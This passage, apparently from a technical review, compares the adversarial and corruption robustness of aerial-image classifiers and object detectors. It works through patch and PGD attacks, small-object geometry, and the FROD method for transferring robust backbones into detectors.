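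The digital tests gave different results. The four attacks had broadly similar effects on most detectors. Mei and colleagues found the Swin Transformer detector the most resilient overall and Faster R-CNN fairly easy to attack, even though it leads one of the physical rankings. A detector's rank seems to depend on the patch, the measure and whether the patch was printed, so there is no single robustness ranking to compare with the classifiers.

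Swin Transformer is the only architecture named in both the classifier and detector halves of the benchmark. As a classifier, it resisted perturbations from convolutional networks fairly well. As a detector, it kept a mean confidence of at least 0.886 under on-aircraft patches computed on any of the other 19 detectors, but CBA backgrounds from 18 of those 19 reduced its mean confidence to below 0.4. So it resisted some transferred attacks in both tasks, but failed against most CBA backgrounds, which have no counterpart in the classifier tests.

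### Why the two halves cannot measure transfer

The results can't show whether detectors are more robust than classifiers, because the two groups faced different kinds of attack. AutoAttack left every classifier with almost no correct labels, while many detectors still found aircraft that had a patch beside them. The study doesn't show how the same detectors would do under AutoAttack's kind of perturbation, or how the classifiers would do with a patch on the runway.

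The classifiers were also trained on AID and the detectors on DOTA, and the study does not pair a classifier with a detector built from the same trained weights. Even if the two rankings matched perfectly, the reason could be a shared architecture rather than anything a detector gained from a classifier's weights.

A more basic problem than the mismatched attacks and models is that none of the models had adversarial training, so the classifiers had no robustness from such training to transfer to the detectors. Mei and colleagues also did not try the separate method of training the detectors against patches.

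### The same backbones on AID and DIOR

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary image damage, comes closer to a matched comparison. It tests Earth-observation foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images and then adapted to different tasks. It applies 12 corruptions, such as haze, blur, noise, missing stripes and rotation, at five levels of severity. Eight of the backbones appear in both the scene classification test on AID and the object detection test on DIOR.

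Four of these backbones (SatMAE, ScaleMAE, RVSA and SatMAE++) learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The other four, two sizes each of RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP, learned by matching images to text. The table gives accuracy on AID and mAP on DIOR for clean images, the average of each over the corruptions, and the share of the clean score lost.

| Backbone | AID, clean → corrupted | Share lost | DIOR, clean → corrupted | Share lost |
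|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | 72.1 → 59.9 | 17% | 62.3 → 56.8 | 9% |
| ScaleMAE | 75.8 → 50.3 | 34% | 70.2 → 63.2 | 10% |
| RVSA | 84.6 → 55.3 | 35% | 71.0 → 62.5 | 12% |
| SatMAE++ | 91.4 → 67.5 | 26% | 65.2 → 59.5 | 9% |
| RemoteCLIP, base | 96.9 → 89.0 | 8% | 60.4 → 54.9 | 9% |
| RemoteCLIP, large | 95.5 → 90.3 | 5% | 70.2 → 64.0 | 9% |
| GeoRSCLIP, base | 96.9 → 88.7 | 9% | 60.2 → 54.7 | 9% |
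| GeoRSCLIP, large | 97.4 → 91.8 | 6% | 69.8 → 63.4 | 9% |

In classification on AID, the least robust backbone loses more than six times the share of its score that the most robust one loses. In detection on DIOR, six of the eight backbones lose about 9%. ScaleMAE and RVSA do worst on both tasks, so the classification results give some information about detection robustness, but they would have poorly predicted the differences among the other six.

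Li and colleagues conclude that larger backbones are more robust in classification but may be more sensitive in detection. The large RemoteCLIP loses more mAP than the base version, 6.2 points against 5.5, but it starts almost 10 points higher, so both lose nearly the same share of their clean scores. The larger versions also divide the image into smaller patches (14 pixels across instead of 32), so model size is not the only difference.

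Motion blur was the most damaging corruption for seven of the eight backbones on AID, while changing the scale was the most damaging for seven of the eight on DIOR. At the highest severity, scaling halves the size of everything in the image, so a car 20 pixels long shrinks to 10 and can become unrecognisable even when the scene as a whole is still recognisable.

The two tests still differ in ways that could explain part of the result. The AID images are 256 × 256 pixels and the DIOR images are 800 × 800. If the images were blurred after resizing, a 10-pixel blur covers about three times as much of an AID image's width as of a DIOR image's. For AID, Li and colleagues added a single linear layer to the backbone and trained for 100 epochs. For DIOR, they added a feature pyramid and a new Oriented R-CNN head, which detects objects with tilted boxes, and trained for 12 epochs. The larger detection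 head may compensate for some of the damage to the features, or accuracy and mAP may respond differently to the same damage.

Results on corruptions also can't replace results on attacks. Haze is the same whichever network receives it, while an attacker searches for the change that hurts one network most. Mei and colleagues tested both, and Swin-T led their classifiers under salt-and-pepper noise, fog, rain and snow, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Among the detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 ranked in the top two under all seven kinds of natural noise, but neither ranked first under any patch attack. REOBench suggests the hypothesis that large differences in robustness between classifiers may shrink when the same backbones go into detectors, but testing this for attacks requires attacking both the classifiers and the detectors.

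### An experiment that would measure transfer

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) describes the transfer of robustness from backbones to downstream tasks as under-explored. A direct test on overhead images would use the same backbone architecture, perturbation budget, attack family and images for both classification and detection.

The images need both scene labels and object boxes. Annotators could add a scene label to each DIOR image, or draw boxes around the aircraft and vehicles in AID. The classifier and the detector should receive the images at the same size, because enlarging an image gives the attacker more values to change and each object more pixels.

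Researchers would train two copies of the backbone on the same data, one normally and one adversarially, and use each copy in a classifier and a detector. In one version of the detector, the backbone would stay frozen while the head trains on clean images. In the other, the backbone would keep training along with the head. Comparing the two versions would help show whether robustness is lost because the head cannot use it or because further training erases it.

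A PGD attack with many steps and several random starts would suit both tasks, with a budget of 8/255 as the main setting. The attacker would maximise the classification loss against the classifier, and the combined loss for classes, boxes and confidence against the detector. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) already includes a tool that runs FGSM, BIM and PGD on many detectors, though its datasets contain everyday images.

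A further attack could ignore both sets of labels and push the backbone's features as far as possible from their clean values:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$$

With a frozen backbone, the classifier and the detector would then receive the same attacked image. The benchmark should use this shared attack in addition to attacks on each task's own loss, because an attack designed to work across tasks may be weak on one of them. *Cross-Task Attack* (2024) reports that DR, an earlier cross-task method, lowered the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers by only about 14% on average.

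Accuracy and AP would still be on different scales. One way round this is to repeat the attack at several budgets and find the budget $\epsilon_{1/2}$ at which each model's score $S$ falls to half its clean value:

$$S(\epsilon_{1/2}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,S(0)$$

For Tasneem and Islam's EuroSAT networks, interpolating between the tested budgets gives about 1/255 with ordinary training and 3.4/255 with adversarial training. If the same change of backbone raised a detector's value from 1/255 to only 1.5/255, most of the gain would not have transferred. Halving AP is not strictly equivalent to halving accuracy, so the benchmark should report the full curves alongside this number, with separate AP curves for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

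## One airfield image scored as a scene and as a set of aircraft

Some obstacles to carrying robustness from a classifier into a detector follow from how the two tasks are defined, and a hypothetical example can show them without any training. The example is an airfield image of 800 by 800 pixels with 40 parked aircraft, each filling a box of 16 by 16 pixels. The number and size of the aircraft would be ordinary in DOTA. At 2.5 metres per pixel, the image would cover 2 kilometres a side, and a 40-metre airliner would be 16 pixels long. The aircraft cover 10,240 of the 640,000 pixels, or 1.6% of the image.

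### The two losses

Suppose that both models receive the image at full size. (Many classifiers would first shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels, leaving each aircraft less than 5 pixels wide.) The last layer of the classifier's backbone has a stride of 32, which means that neighbouring feature cells are 32 pixels apart, so the backbone produces a grid of 25 × 25 cells. If $g_{uv}$ is the feature vector in cell $(u,v)$, the classifier's loss is

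$$L_{scene} = -\log p_{airport}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\frac{1}{625}\sum_{u,v} g_{uv} + b\right)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the last layer and softmax turns its raw scores into probabilities. The network averages over the whole image first, and the loss then has a single term.

A detector's loss has separate terms for each object. In the form used in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, each object contributes a class term and a box term, which makes 80 terms for this airfield:

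$$L_{det} = \sum_{i=1}^{40} l_{cls}(\hat c_i, c_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{40} l_{box}(\hat b_i, b_i)$$

This short form leaves out the empty tarmac, where the detector has to learn to report nothing. *FCOS* (2019) introduced a one-stage detector that makes a prediction at every location of its feature grids, and *SpectMamba* (2025), which describes a detector for medical images, gives the full loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{pos}}\sum_{j} L_{cls}(p_j, c_j^*) + \frac{1}{N_{pos}}\sum_{j \in \text{objects}} \left[L_{box}(t_j, t_j^*) + L_{ctr}(o_j, o_j^*)\right]$$

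The class term covers every location $j$, while the box and "centre-ness" terms cover only the $N_{pos}$ locations that lie on an object. Centre-ness reflects how far a location is from the middle of its object.

Since nearly all locations are background, their class terms could swamp those of the aircraft. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, dealt with this by shrinking the loss wherever the network is already right:

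$$FL(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and $\gamma = 2$ worked best. Suppose 160 locations lie on aircraft with $p_t = 0.9$, and about 13,000 lie on background with $p_t = 0.99$. The total loss from the background is then about 8 times that from the aircraft under plain cross-entropy, but only about one-thirteenth of it under the focal loss.

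An attacker who maximises the focal loss gets little gradient from plain tarmac and more from patches of ground that already look slightly like aircraft. Focal loss also shrinks the gradient from confidently detected aircraft, so maximising plain cross-entropy might be a stronger attack on them.

### An airport with no aircraft

A classifier can still label an image "airport" after an attack that hides every aircraft from a detector. Suppose "airport" leads the next class by 4 points in raw score, which makes it about 55 times as probable. Because the last layer is linear, this lead is the average of the leads in the 625 cells, plus a constant. Suppose also that each aircraft is in its own cell and that the detector finds each one with 0.9 confidence.

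An attack that lowers an aircraft's raw score by 2.4 takes its confidence from 0.9 to about 0.45, below the common cut-off of 0.5. If it does this to all 40 aircraft, the detector returns none. If the same perturbation also lowers the lead of "airport" by 2.4 in those 40 cells, the average lead falls by 2.4 × 40/625 = 0.15, to 3.85. The classifier still labels the image "airport", so the image counts as correct in its robust accuracy.

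Averaging protects the label only against local changes. An attacker targeting the label can perturb all 625 cells at once, and undefended classifiers lose almost all their accuracy under such attacks. The label can also change to "runway" while the detector still finds most of the aircraft. Label robustness and box robustness are therefore separate properties, even when the classifier and detector share a backbone.

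### Counting the decisions

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) lists feature maps at several scales and several candidate boxes per location among the things detection adds to classification. The number of candidate boxes is easy to calculate for a detector with strides of 8 to 128 pixels.

| Stride in pixels | Grid | Locations | Cells covered by one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 4 |
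| 16 | 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 32 | 25 × 25 | 625 | 1/4 |
| 64 | 13 × 13 | 169 | 1/16 |
| 128 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 1/64 |

The detector scores a total of 13,343 locations for each of DOTA's 15 classes, which gives about 200,000 class scores for this one image. A classifier trained on AID computes 30 scores, and its answer is right as long as the correct class has the largest one.

If an attack produces a false alarm at just 0.1% of the locations, the detector returns about 13 boxes with nothing in them. Their effect on AP depends on their confidence. If the detector still finds all 40 aircraft, AP stays at 1 when the false boxes rank below every aircraft and falls to 40/53, or about 0.75, when they rank above every aircraft.

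RetinaNet, the detector that Lin and colleagues built to test the focal loss, scores nine anchors at each location. Anchors are preset boxes of different sizes and shapes, which the network then adjusts. The airfield image would have 120,087 anchors, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate would give 120 false boxes. If all of these ranked above the correct boxes, AP would be 0.25. Removing duplicates would help if many of the false boxes overlapped. A two-stage detector passes only one or two thousand candidates to its second stage, where the same rate would give one or two false boxes. However, an attacker can also target the first stage.

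Misses do not build up in the same way, because AP gives credit for each aircraft found. If each of the 40 aircraft had a 90% chance of still being detected under attack, independently of the others, the chance of detecting all 40 would be only 1.5%. But the expected result would be 36 aircraft found and an AP of around 0.9 if there were no false alarms. A larger number of objects does not lower AP by itself, while a larger area of background gives false alarms more places to occur. In *On the Importance of Backbone*, attacks on three kinds of detector mainly caused missed objects and background reported as objects.

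### One budget for forty aircraft

A budget of 8/255 applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker who changes every pixel on one aircraft by 8 steps can still change every pixel on the next by 8 steps. The two attacks can conflict only at pixels in the receptive fields of both detections, where a receptive field is the part of the image that can influence an output. Aircraft far apart share few or no such pixels, so attacking one does little to limit attacks on the others.

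If the total change to the image is limited, altering more aircraft leaves less change for each. Lébé and colleagues limit the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and in one of their examples the limit is 2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On the airfield, an attacker who altered only one aircraft could change each of its 768 colour values by about 18/255, but only by 2.9/255 if the change were spread evenly over 40 aircraft. Results under a total limit and a per-value limit may therefore differ most for images with many objects.

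### What attackable context does to a small object

A linear model shows how surroundings could make small objects easier to attack. Let the detector's score for one aircraft be a weighted sum of the pixel values in its receptive field $F$:

$$s = \sum_{i \in F} w_i x_i$$

The aircraft occupies a smaller set of pixels $O$ and differs from the tarmac by a contrast $c$ at each of them. At best, the signs of these differences match the signs of the weights, and the aircraft raises the score by $c\sum_{O}|w_i|$. The attacker may change every pixel in the field by $\epsilon$ and picks the sign that lowers the score, which removes $\epsilon\sum_{F}|w_i|$. The ratio of the aircraft's evidence to the attack is

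$$R = \frac{c}{\epsilon}\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_{i \in O}|w_i|}{\sum_{i \in F}|w_i|}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the total weight that falls on the aircraft itself. If $R$ is below 1, the attack can cancel all the evidence for the aircraft.

With a contrast of 40/255 and a budget of 4/255, an object that fills its receptive field has $\rho = 1$, and its evidence is ten times as large as the attack. If the object fills only 16 by 16 pixels of a 128 by 128 field and all pixels have equal weight, $\rho$ is 256/16,384, or 1/64, and $R$ falls to about 0.16. The attack is then more than six times as large as the evidence, although the aircraft's contrast with the tarmac has not changed. Under the same assumptions, the object would have to be about 40 pixels wide for its evidence to equal the attack.

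In this model, small aircraft are at a disadvantage only because of their surroundings. If the attacker can change only the aircraft's own pixels, or if the network gives the surroundings no weight, the ratio is $c/\epsilon = 10$ for an aircraft of any size.

A scene label resembles the object that fills its field, because evidence for "airport" can come from the runway, the terminal and the aprons across the whole image. This spread of evidence makes the label more robust only if the cues have enough contrast. If the network recognises a class by a faint texture with a contrast of 3/255, a 4/255 perturbation is enough to cause a misclassification, however much of the image the texture covers.

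Real networks weight pixels unequally, usually giving more weight to the middle of the receptive field, so the figure of 0.16 is not a prediction. With a contrast ten times the budget, the ratio reaches 1 when the aircraft's own pixels carry 10% of the weight, and 5 when they carry half. The model also leaves out useful evidence from context, such as the tarmac that aircraft tend to stand on. Training could therefore change the result a great deal by changing how much the network relies on the surroundings.

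In the same model, nearby aircraft give one another some protection, but not enough to stop an attack. Suppose two aircraft are parked 20 pixels apart, so their 128-pixel fields share 84% of their pixels. If the weights for the two have unrelated signs, a change to a shared pixel lowers both scores about half of the time and otherwise lowers one while raising the other. An attack on both at once then has about 58% of its full strength against each. With weights of equal magnitude, that is still almost four times the strength it needs.

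### Four pixels of error

A detector can also recognise an aircraft but fail to score because it misplaces the box. If the predicted box for a 16-pixel aircraft is the right size but 4 pixels off on both axes, it overlaps the true box by 12 by 12 pixels. The IoU is 144/368, or 0.39, which is below the 0.5 that AP50 requires, so the prediction counts as a false alarm and the aircraft as a miss. A 128-pixel object with the same error has an IoU of 0.88. The table gives the largest shift on both axes that still meets the threshold for each box size.

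| Side of the box | IoU after a 4-pixel shift | Largest shift at IoU 0.5 | Largest shift at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 px | 0.39 | 2.9 px | 1.2 px |
| 32 px | 0.62 | 5.9 px | 2.4 px |
| 64 px | 0.78 | 11.7 px | 4.7 px |
| 128 px | 0.88 | 23.5 px | 9.5 px |

These values come from geometry alone, so they would explain why small objects are more vulnerable only if attacks moved small boxes by about as many pixels as large ones. The design of many detectors makes that less likely. RetinaNet predicts shifts relative to anchor size, so an error of 0.1 in its output moves a box by 12.8 pixels for a 128-pixel anchor and by 3.2 pixels for a 32-pixel one. If anchors fit their objects, the same output error lowers IoU by the same amount at every size.

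RetinaNet's smallest anchors, at 32 by 32 pixels, are too large for the aircraft in the example. A shift of 3.2 pixels along each axis is 10% of the anchor's width but 20% of the aircraft's, and it lowers the IoU to 0.47. The 128-pixel object moves by only 10% of its width, so its IoU falls only to 0.68.

*On the Importance of Backbone* found that attacks mostly cause misses and background errors, so misplaced boxes are probably not their main effect. But that breakdown combines objects of all sizes, so box errors could still matter more for small ones. Box errors may also matter more once a defence makes the class scores robust. Lébé and colleagues, for example, limit how much a perturbation can change their detector's class scores but put no such limit on the part that predicts boxes.

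### Detail lost at a stride of 32

At a stride of 32, a 16-pixel aircraft covers a quarter of one cell, and two aircraft parked side by side can fall into the same cell. If the network averaged the pixels in each cell, the aircraft's contrast of 40/255 would shrink to 10/255. An attacker who changed every pixel in the cell by 4/255 in the same direction would shift the average by the same amount. The ratio of the aircraft's contrast to the perturbation would therefore fall from 10 to 2.5. At a stride of 64, the averaged contrast would be 2.5/255, which is smaller than the perturbation.

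Networks do more than average their input, and each cell in the last layer of a ResNet-50 holds 2,048 numbers that could in principle record that there are two aircraft and where each one stands. Whether they do depends on training, and training a network only to name the scene does little to preserve such detail. Lin and colleagues found that a detector using only the last layer of a ResNet had low AP even on clean images.

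Detectors therefore use finer grids for small objects. RetinaNet builds its grids with a feature pyramid, which adds information from the coarse layers to the finer ones. Its finest grid has a stride of 8, so the aircraft covers four cells. Lin and colleagues left out an even finer grid with a stride of 4 to save computation.

The anchors are also a problem for objects this small. A 16-pixel aircraft can have an IoU of at most 0.25 with any RetinaNet anchor, and Lin and colleagues treat anchors with an IoU below 0.4 as background during training. The detector would therefore learn to ignore all 40 aircraft. Developers can avoid this by using smaller anchors, enlarging the image, or always assigning each object its best anchor. Such a failure would be unrelated to any attack, but it would lower clean AP and so leave less AP for an attack to remove.

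The features at a stride of 8 come from the middle of the network. A perturbation could change them considerably without changing a robust classifier's label, as long as later layers cancel the change. A detection head that reads these features directly would still receive the change, so adversarial training of a classifier may give the least protection to the features that matter most for small aircraft. Measuring how far an attack moves the features at each stride would test this hypothesis.

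### Tests of the context explanation

The counts and the IoU values hold for any detector with these strides and boxes, but how much a trained network relies on context has to be measured. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested this by placing a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in the top-left corner of everyday photographs measuring 416 by 416. They optimised the patch to stop the detector YOLOv2 from recognising one chosen class. They used only photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, and ignored false alarms on the patch itself.

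The patch lowered mAP from 76.0 to 55.4. A plain white patch or random noise in the same corner had almost no effect, so the loss came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the picture. Saha and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the detector's use of context, this time with a single patch per class that had to work on new images.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP with the patch |
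|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Later layers limited to single cells | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained with objects pasted into other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Penalty on the use of context | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Adversarial training with patches | 70.5 | 50.5 |

Limiting the later layers to single cells shrinks the receptive field. This removed the patch's effect completely, as the linear model predicts, but lowered performance on clean images by 17 points. The penalty was a better compromise. For each detection, Saha and colleagues computed how strongly the score depends on the features at each position of an intermediate layer, and trained the network to keep as much of that dependence as possible inside the object's box. This is close to raising $\rho$ directly. It recovered 8.6 of the 20.6 points lost to the patch, with almost no loss on clean images.

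These results are good evidence that detectors use context and that attackers can exploit it, but they do not show that small objects are more vulnerable to such attacks. Trains and aeroplanes, which tend to be large in everyday photographs, lost the most, about 35 points each in the first experiment. The patch is also a different threat from a faint perturbation of the whole image, as are the printed backgrounds that Mei and colleagues used to hide model aircraft.

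An aerial experiment by Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, gives more indirect support. They trained a car detector on 780 images from a fixed camera above a street and attacked it with patches on the car roofs, computed with knowledge of the defence. When the detector was trained with random patches on the cars, its mean confidence under attack was 0.25. Adding a training phase that blacked out everything outside the cars' boxes raised this to 0.59.

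That phase also made the detector report background as cars, and AP on clean images fell from 1.00 to 0.64. A last phase that mixed masked and ordinary images brought clean AP back to 1.00 and left confidence under attack at 0.62. But the patches were on the cars, so the attacker was not using the context. Masking may have helped by making the network rely more on the car itself, which would raise $\rho$, or by making it more confident in general. AP under attack changed much less than confidence, from 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning with simulated weather to 0.97 with the full method.

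Wang and colleagues also tested context more directly by placing patches around the cars, and mean confidence was 0.78. They reused an existing patch that does not account for the defence, because computing a new one would have taken over 600 times as much computation as a roof patch. The detector may therefore still be vulnerable to a patch designed against the defence.

### Tests of the resolution explanation

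The closest evidence on the loss of detail comes from ordinary image damage. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that search for objects described in words. They removed fine detail from COCO photographs by shrinking them by a factor of up to 32 and enlarging them again. They measured robustness as the share of the clean score that remained.

Detectors kept more of their score on objects above 96 by 96 pixels than on those below 32 by 32. Across the COCO classes, the correlation between average object size and robustness was 0.52, so size leaves much of the variation unexplained. Detectors were also very robust on images with one or two objects, and became less so as the number rose to about ten. Crowded images tend to contain smaller objects, so the two effects are hard to separate. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference.

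Pathak and colleagues also compared the features of clean and damaged images at several depths in the backbone. The features overlapped less in the shallow layers than in the deep ones. Detectors depend on the shallower layers for fine detail, so this fits the concern about stride-8 features. The comparison is only visual, though. Shrinking an image also removes detail that an attack with a small budget leaves in place, so an attack might disturb the layers in a different pattern.

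Detectors also tend to lose more accuracy on small objects under attack. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this for most of the detectors they tested with transfer attacks at 10/255, but they did not vary context or resolution separately. They knew of no research specifically on attacks on small objects or defences for them.

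Enlarging the image would not by itself separate the two factors, because it changes both. Doubling the image's width and height would make each aircraft 32 by 32 pixels and keep more detail in every grid. Each aircraft would also fill four times as much of a 128-pixel receptive field, raising the ratio in the linear model from 0.16 to 0.63 regardless of any gain in detail. To separate the factors, researchers could compute perturbations on the original image and enlarge it afterwards, once with the attacker free to change every pixel and once with changes limited to the aircraft's boxes. If small aircraft did much better under the limited attack, context would be the likelier cause. If enlarging the image still helped under that attack, the loss of detail would matter as well.

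## Putting a robust classifier inside a detector without further adversarial training

The least compute-intensive way to carry robustness into a detector is to build it on the backbone of an adversarially trained classifier and then train it on clean images as usual. *FROD* (Awais, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on everyday photographs, not overhead images. Most of its experiments use Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes such as people, cars and aeroplanes, about 16,000 training photographs and 4,952 test photographs. The detector is a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. VOC scores are AP50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the main attack is ten-step PGD on the classification loss with a budget of 8/255.

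### The plain swap

Awais and colleagues first used the standard training script from the Torchvision software library and changed only the backbone. In this setup, three of the backbone's four blocks continue to train and the batch-normalisation layers stay frozen.

| Backbone | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.648 | 0.0001 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.596 | 0.0039 |

The robust backbone lowered the detector's clean score by 0.052, and under attack the detector kept less than 1% of that score. But training on VOC had changed most of the backbone's weights, so the backbone may no longer have been robust when the detector was attacked. The result therefore doesn't show that a classifier's robustness is of no use to a detector.

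### How ordinary training erases robustness

Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean images but does not limit sensitivity to perturbations. Suppose a detector's score for an aeroplane is a weighted sum of one strong cue with a contrast of 40/255 and ten faint cues with contrasts of 3/255 each. Adversarial training at 8/255 pushes the weights of the faint cues towards zero, because an attacker can reverse all of them. If those weights reach zero and the strong cue has a weight of 1, the score is 40 on a clean image and 32 under attack, in units of 1/255.

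Fine-tuning on clean images raises the weights of the faint cues again, because they help on those images. Once those weights reach 1, the clean score is 40 + 10 × 3 = 70, but the attacked score is 32 + 10 × (3 − 8) = −18. The detector is more confident on clean images but misses the aeroplane under attack. A frozen backbone largely prevents this, because the detection head can't use faint cues that the backbone has filtered out.

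Awais and colleagues tested this by retraining zero to four backbone blocks. Retraining more blocks lowered the score under attack and raised the clean score. They concluded that retraining zero or one block was best.

Classifiers behave much the same way. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) retrained the last blocks of robust classifiers of small photographs on clean images. Robustness held, and even rose slightly, when they retrained only the last few of 17 blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more.

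In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) transferred a robust classifier from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Retraining the last six blocks gave 86.9% accuracy on clean images and 25.4% under a 100-step PGD attack. Retraining the last eight raised clean accuracy to 90.8% but lowered robust accuracy to 18.5%.

Part of this loss can be avoided without adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues also tried rescaling the weights of the retrained layers to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. With eight retrained blocks, this raised robust accuracy from 18.5% to 30.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. FROD does not include such a limit, so it is unclear whether limiting amplification would also help a detector.

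### Updating the batch-normalisation statistics

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature channel so that its values have a standard mean and spread. For a value $a$ in one channel, it computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(a) = w\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. Detection code often freezes these layers because detectors train on only a few images at a time, which makes new estimates noisy. When Awais and colleagues let the layers update instead, the attacked score doubled from 0.102 to 0.203, and the clean score rose from 0.641 to 0.671.

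They attribute the gain to the statistics being specific to a dataset. One way this could work is that the old $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe ImageNet photographs at the size the classifier received them, while the detector receives different photographs, usually at a larger size. If a channel's mean has shifted, subtracting the old mean leaves its values off-centre. The next operation in a ResNet sets negative values to zero, so an off-centre channel may lose useful responses or let through weak ones that it used to suppress. New statistics would bring the values back into the range in which adversarial training had made the later layers stable. (A new $\sigma$ alone would not make the object stand out more from the perturbation, because it scales both by the same factor.)

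Awais and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their comparison may not isolate the effect of the statistics. Torchvision's frozen layers fix $w$ and $b$ as well as $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so unfreezing them may have changed all four.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect in classifiers. When they moved a CIFAR-10 classifier to photographs of house numbers, freezing the statistics of the frozen layers raised robust accuracy from 3.9% to 9.2%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy from 30.2% to 32.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. Updating the statistics therefore does not always help, and anyone building an aerial detector would have to try both settings.

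Most of the improvement over the plain swap seems to come from these two changes. The detector that scored 0.102 also had frozen batch normalisation, so the rise from 0.0039 to 0.102 probably comes mainly from retraining fewer blocks. This explanation is only approximate, because the clean score also rose, from 0.596 to 0.641, whereas retraining fewer blocks lowered it in the block experiment. Some other setting may also have differed.

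### Imitation and late adversarial training

Freezing blocks preserves robustness but stops the backbone from adapting to the new images. As a compromise, Awais and colleagues keep a fixed copy of the robust backbone and penalise the trained backbone for drifting away from it:

$$L_{imi} = \sum_{l} \|g^l(x) - g_0^l(x)\|_p$$

Here $g^l(x)$ is the output of block $l$ in the backbone being trained, and $g_0^l(x)$ is the output of the same block in the fixed copy. This imitation loss makes training less likely to add new cues to the features. When computed on clean images, however, it does not directly limit how far a perturbation can move the features, so two backbones that agree on every clean image may still differ on attacked ones.

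The reported results don't show that the imitation loss helps. With clean training only, detectors that used it scored between 0.093 and 0.099 under attack, depending on the loss's weight. FROD without it scored about 0.20, although the two experiments may have differed in other settings. There is no run with the weight set to zero, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

The evidence from classifiers is mixed. Shafahi and colleagues used a similar penalty on the last features when moving a classifier from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Compared with freezing the features, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 72.1% to 79.4% and left robust accuracy at about 17.6%. But on four other pairs of datasets, Chen and colleagues found that the method always gave lower clean and robust accuracy than plain fine-tuning of the last layers.

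The second addition is a short period of adversarial training at the end. The detector trains on clean images for 30 epochs and then on single-step adversarial images for the remaining 20. Starting this phase later improved the score under attack up to about epoch 35, but starting later than that lowered it. Perturbations that raised only the classification loss worked best, giving a score under attack of 0.252, compared with 0.216 for the box loss and 0.212 for both together. Awais and colleagues suggest this is because the backbone's original adversarial training also used only a classification loss.

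FROD-DAT is the version with both additions. It includes some adversarial training of the detector, so only plain FROD shows what a robust backbone can contribute when the detector is trained on clean images alone.

### Scores on VOC and COCO

The table compares both versions on VOC with two earlier methods, MTD-fast and CWAT, which adversarially train the detector itself. The box attack is also ten-step PGD, but it raises the localisation loss.

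| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 1× |
| MTD-fast | 0.466 | 0.221 | 0.351 | 2.8× |
| CWAT | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.367 | 13.5× |
| FROD | 0.671 | 0.202 | 0.358 | 1× |
| FROD-DAT | 0.648 | 0.252 | 0.419 | 1.9× |

FROD keeps 30% of its clean score under the classification attack, compared with less than 2% for ordinary training. It scores slightly below CWAT under attack in the figures from Awais and colleagues, although they write that it outperforms CWAT. Its advantages over CWAT are that it has a much higher clean score and takes far fewer resources to train.

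How much clean performance FROD loses is less certain. The ordinary detector scores 0.752 here but only 0.648 in the backbone-swap experiment, and Awais and colleagues do not explain the difference. FROD scores 0.671, well below the first figure and slightly above the second.

The training times also leave out the training of the robust classifier itself. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* reports that adversarial pretraining on ImageNet takes three to four times as much computation as ordinary pretraining. Developers can skip this step by downloading a public robust model, but one trained on overhead images may be hard to find.

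On COCO, which has 80 classes and many more small objects, FROD's AP50 was 0.415 on clean images, 0.121 under the classification attack and 0.246 under the box attack. FROD-DAT scored 0.356, 0.153 and 0.253. FROD kept 29% of its clean score under the classification attack, almost the same share as on VOC. Neither set of results separates objects by size, so the loss on small objects could be larger despite the similar shares.

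The comparison with CWAT on COCO is hard to trust. CWAT's clean score of 0.237 is listed under the strict COCO measure, but its attacked scores of 0.142 and 0.155 are listed under AP50. FROD-DAT is ahead under both attacks if those scores are listed correctly. CWAT would be ahead if its attacked scores also belong under the strict measure, where FROD-DAT scores only 0.088 and 0.110.

### Would FROD survive a stronger attack?

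Ten-step PGD may not be enough to measure FROD's robustness. Going from single-step FGSM to ten-step PGD lowered FROD's score under classification attacks from 0.498 to 0.202, while CWAT's fell only from 0.325 to 0.224. An attack with more steps could lower FROD's score further.

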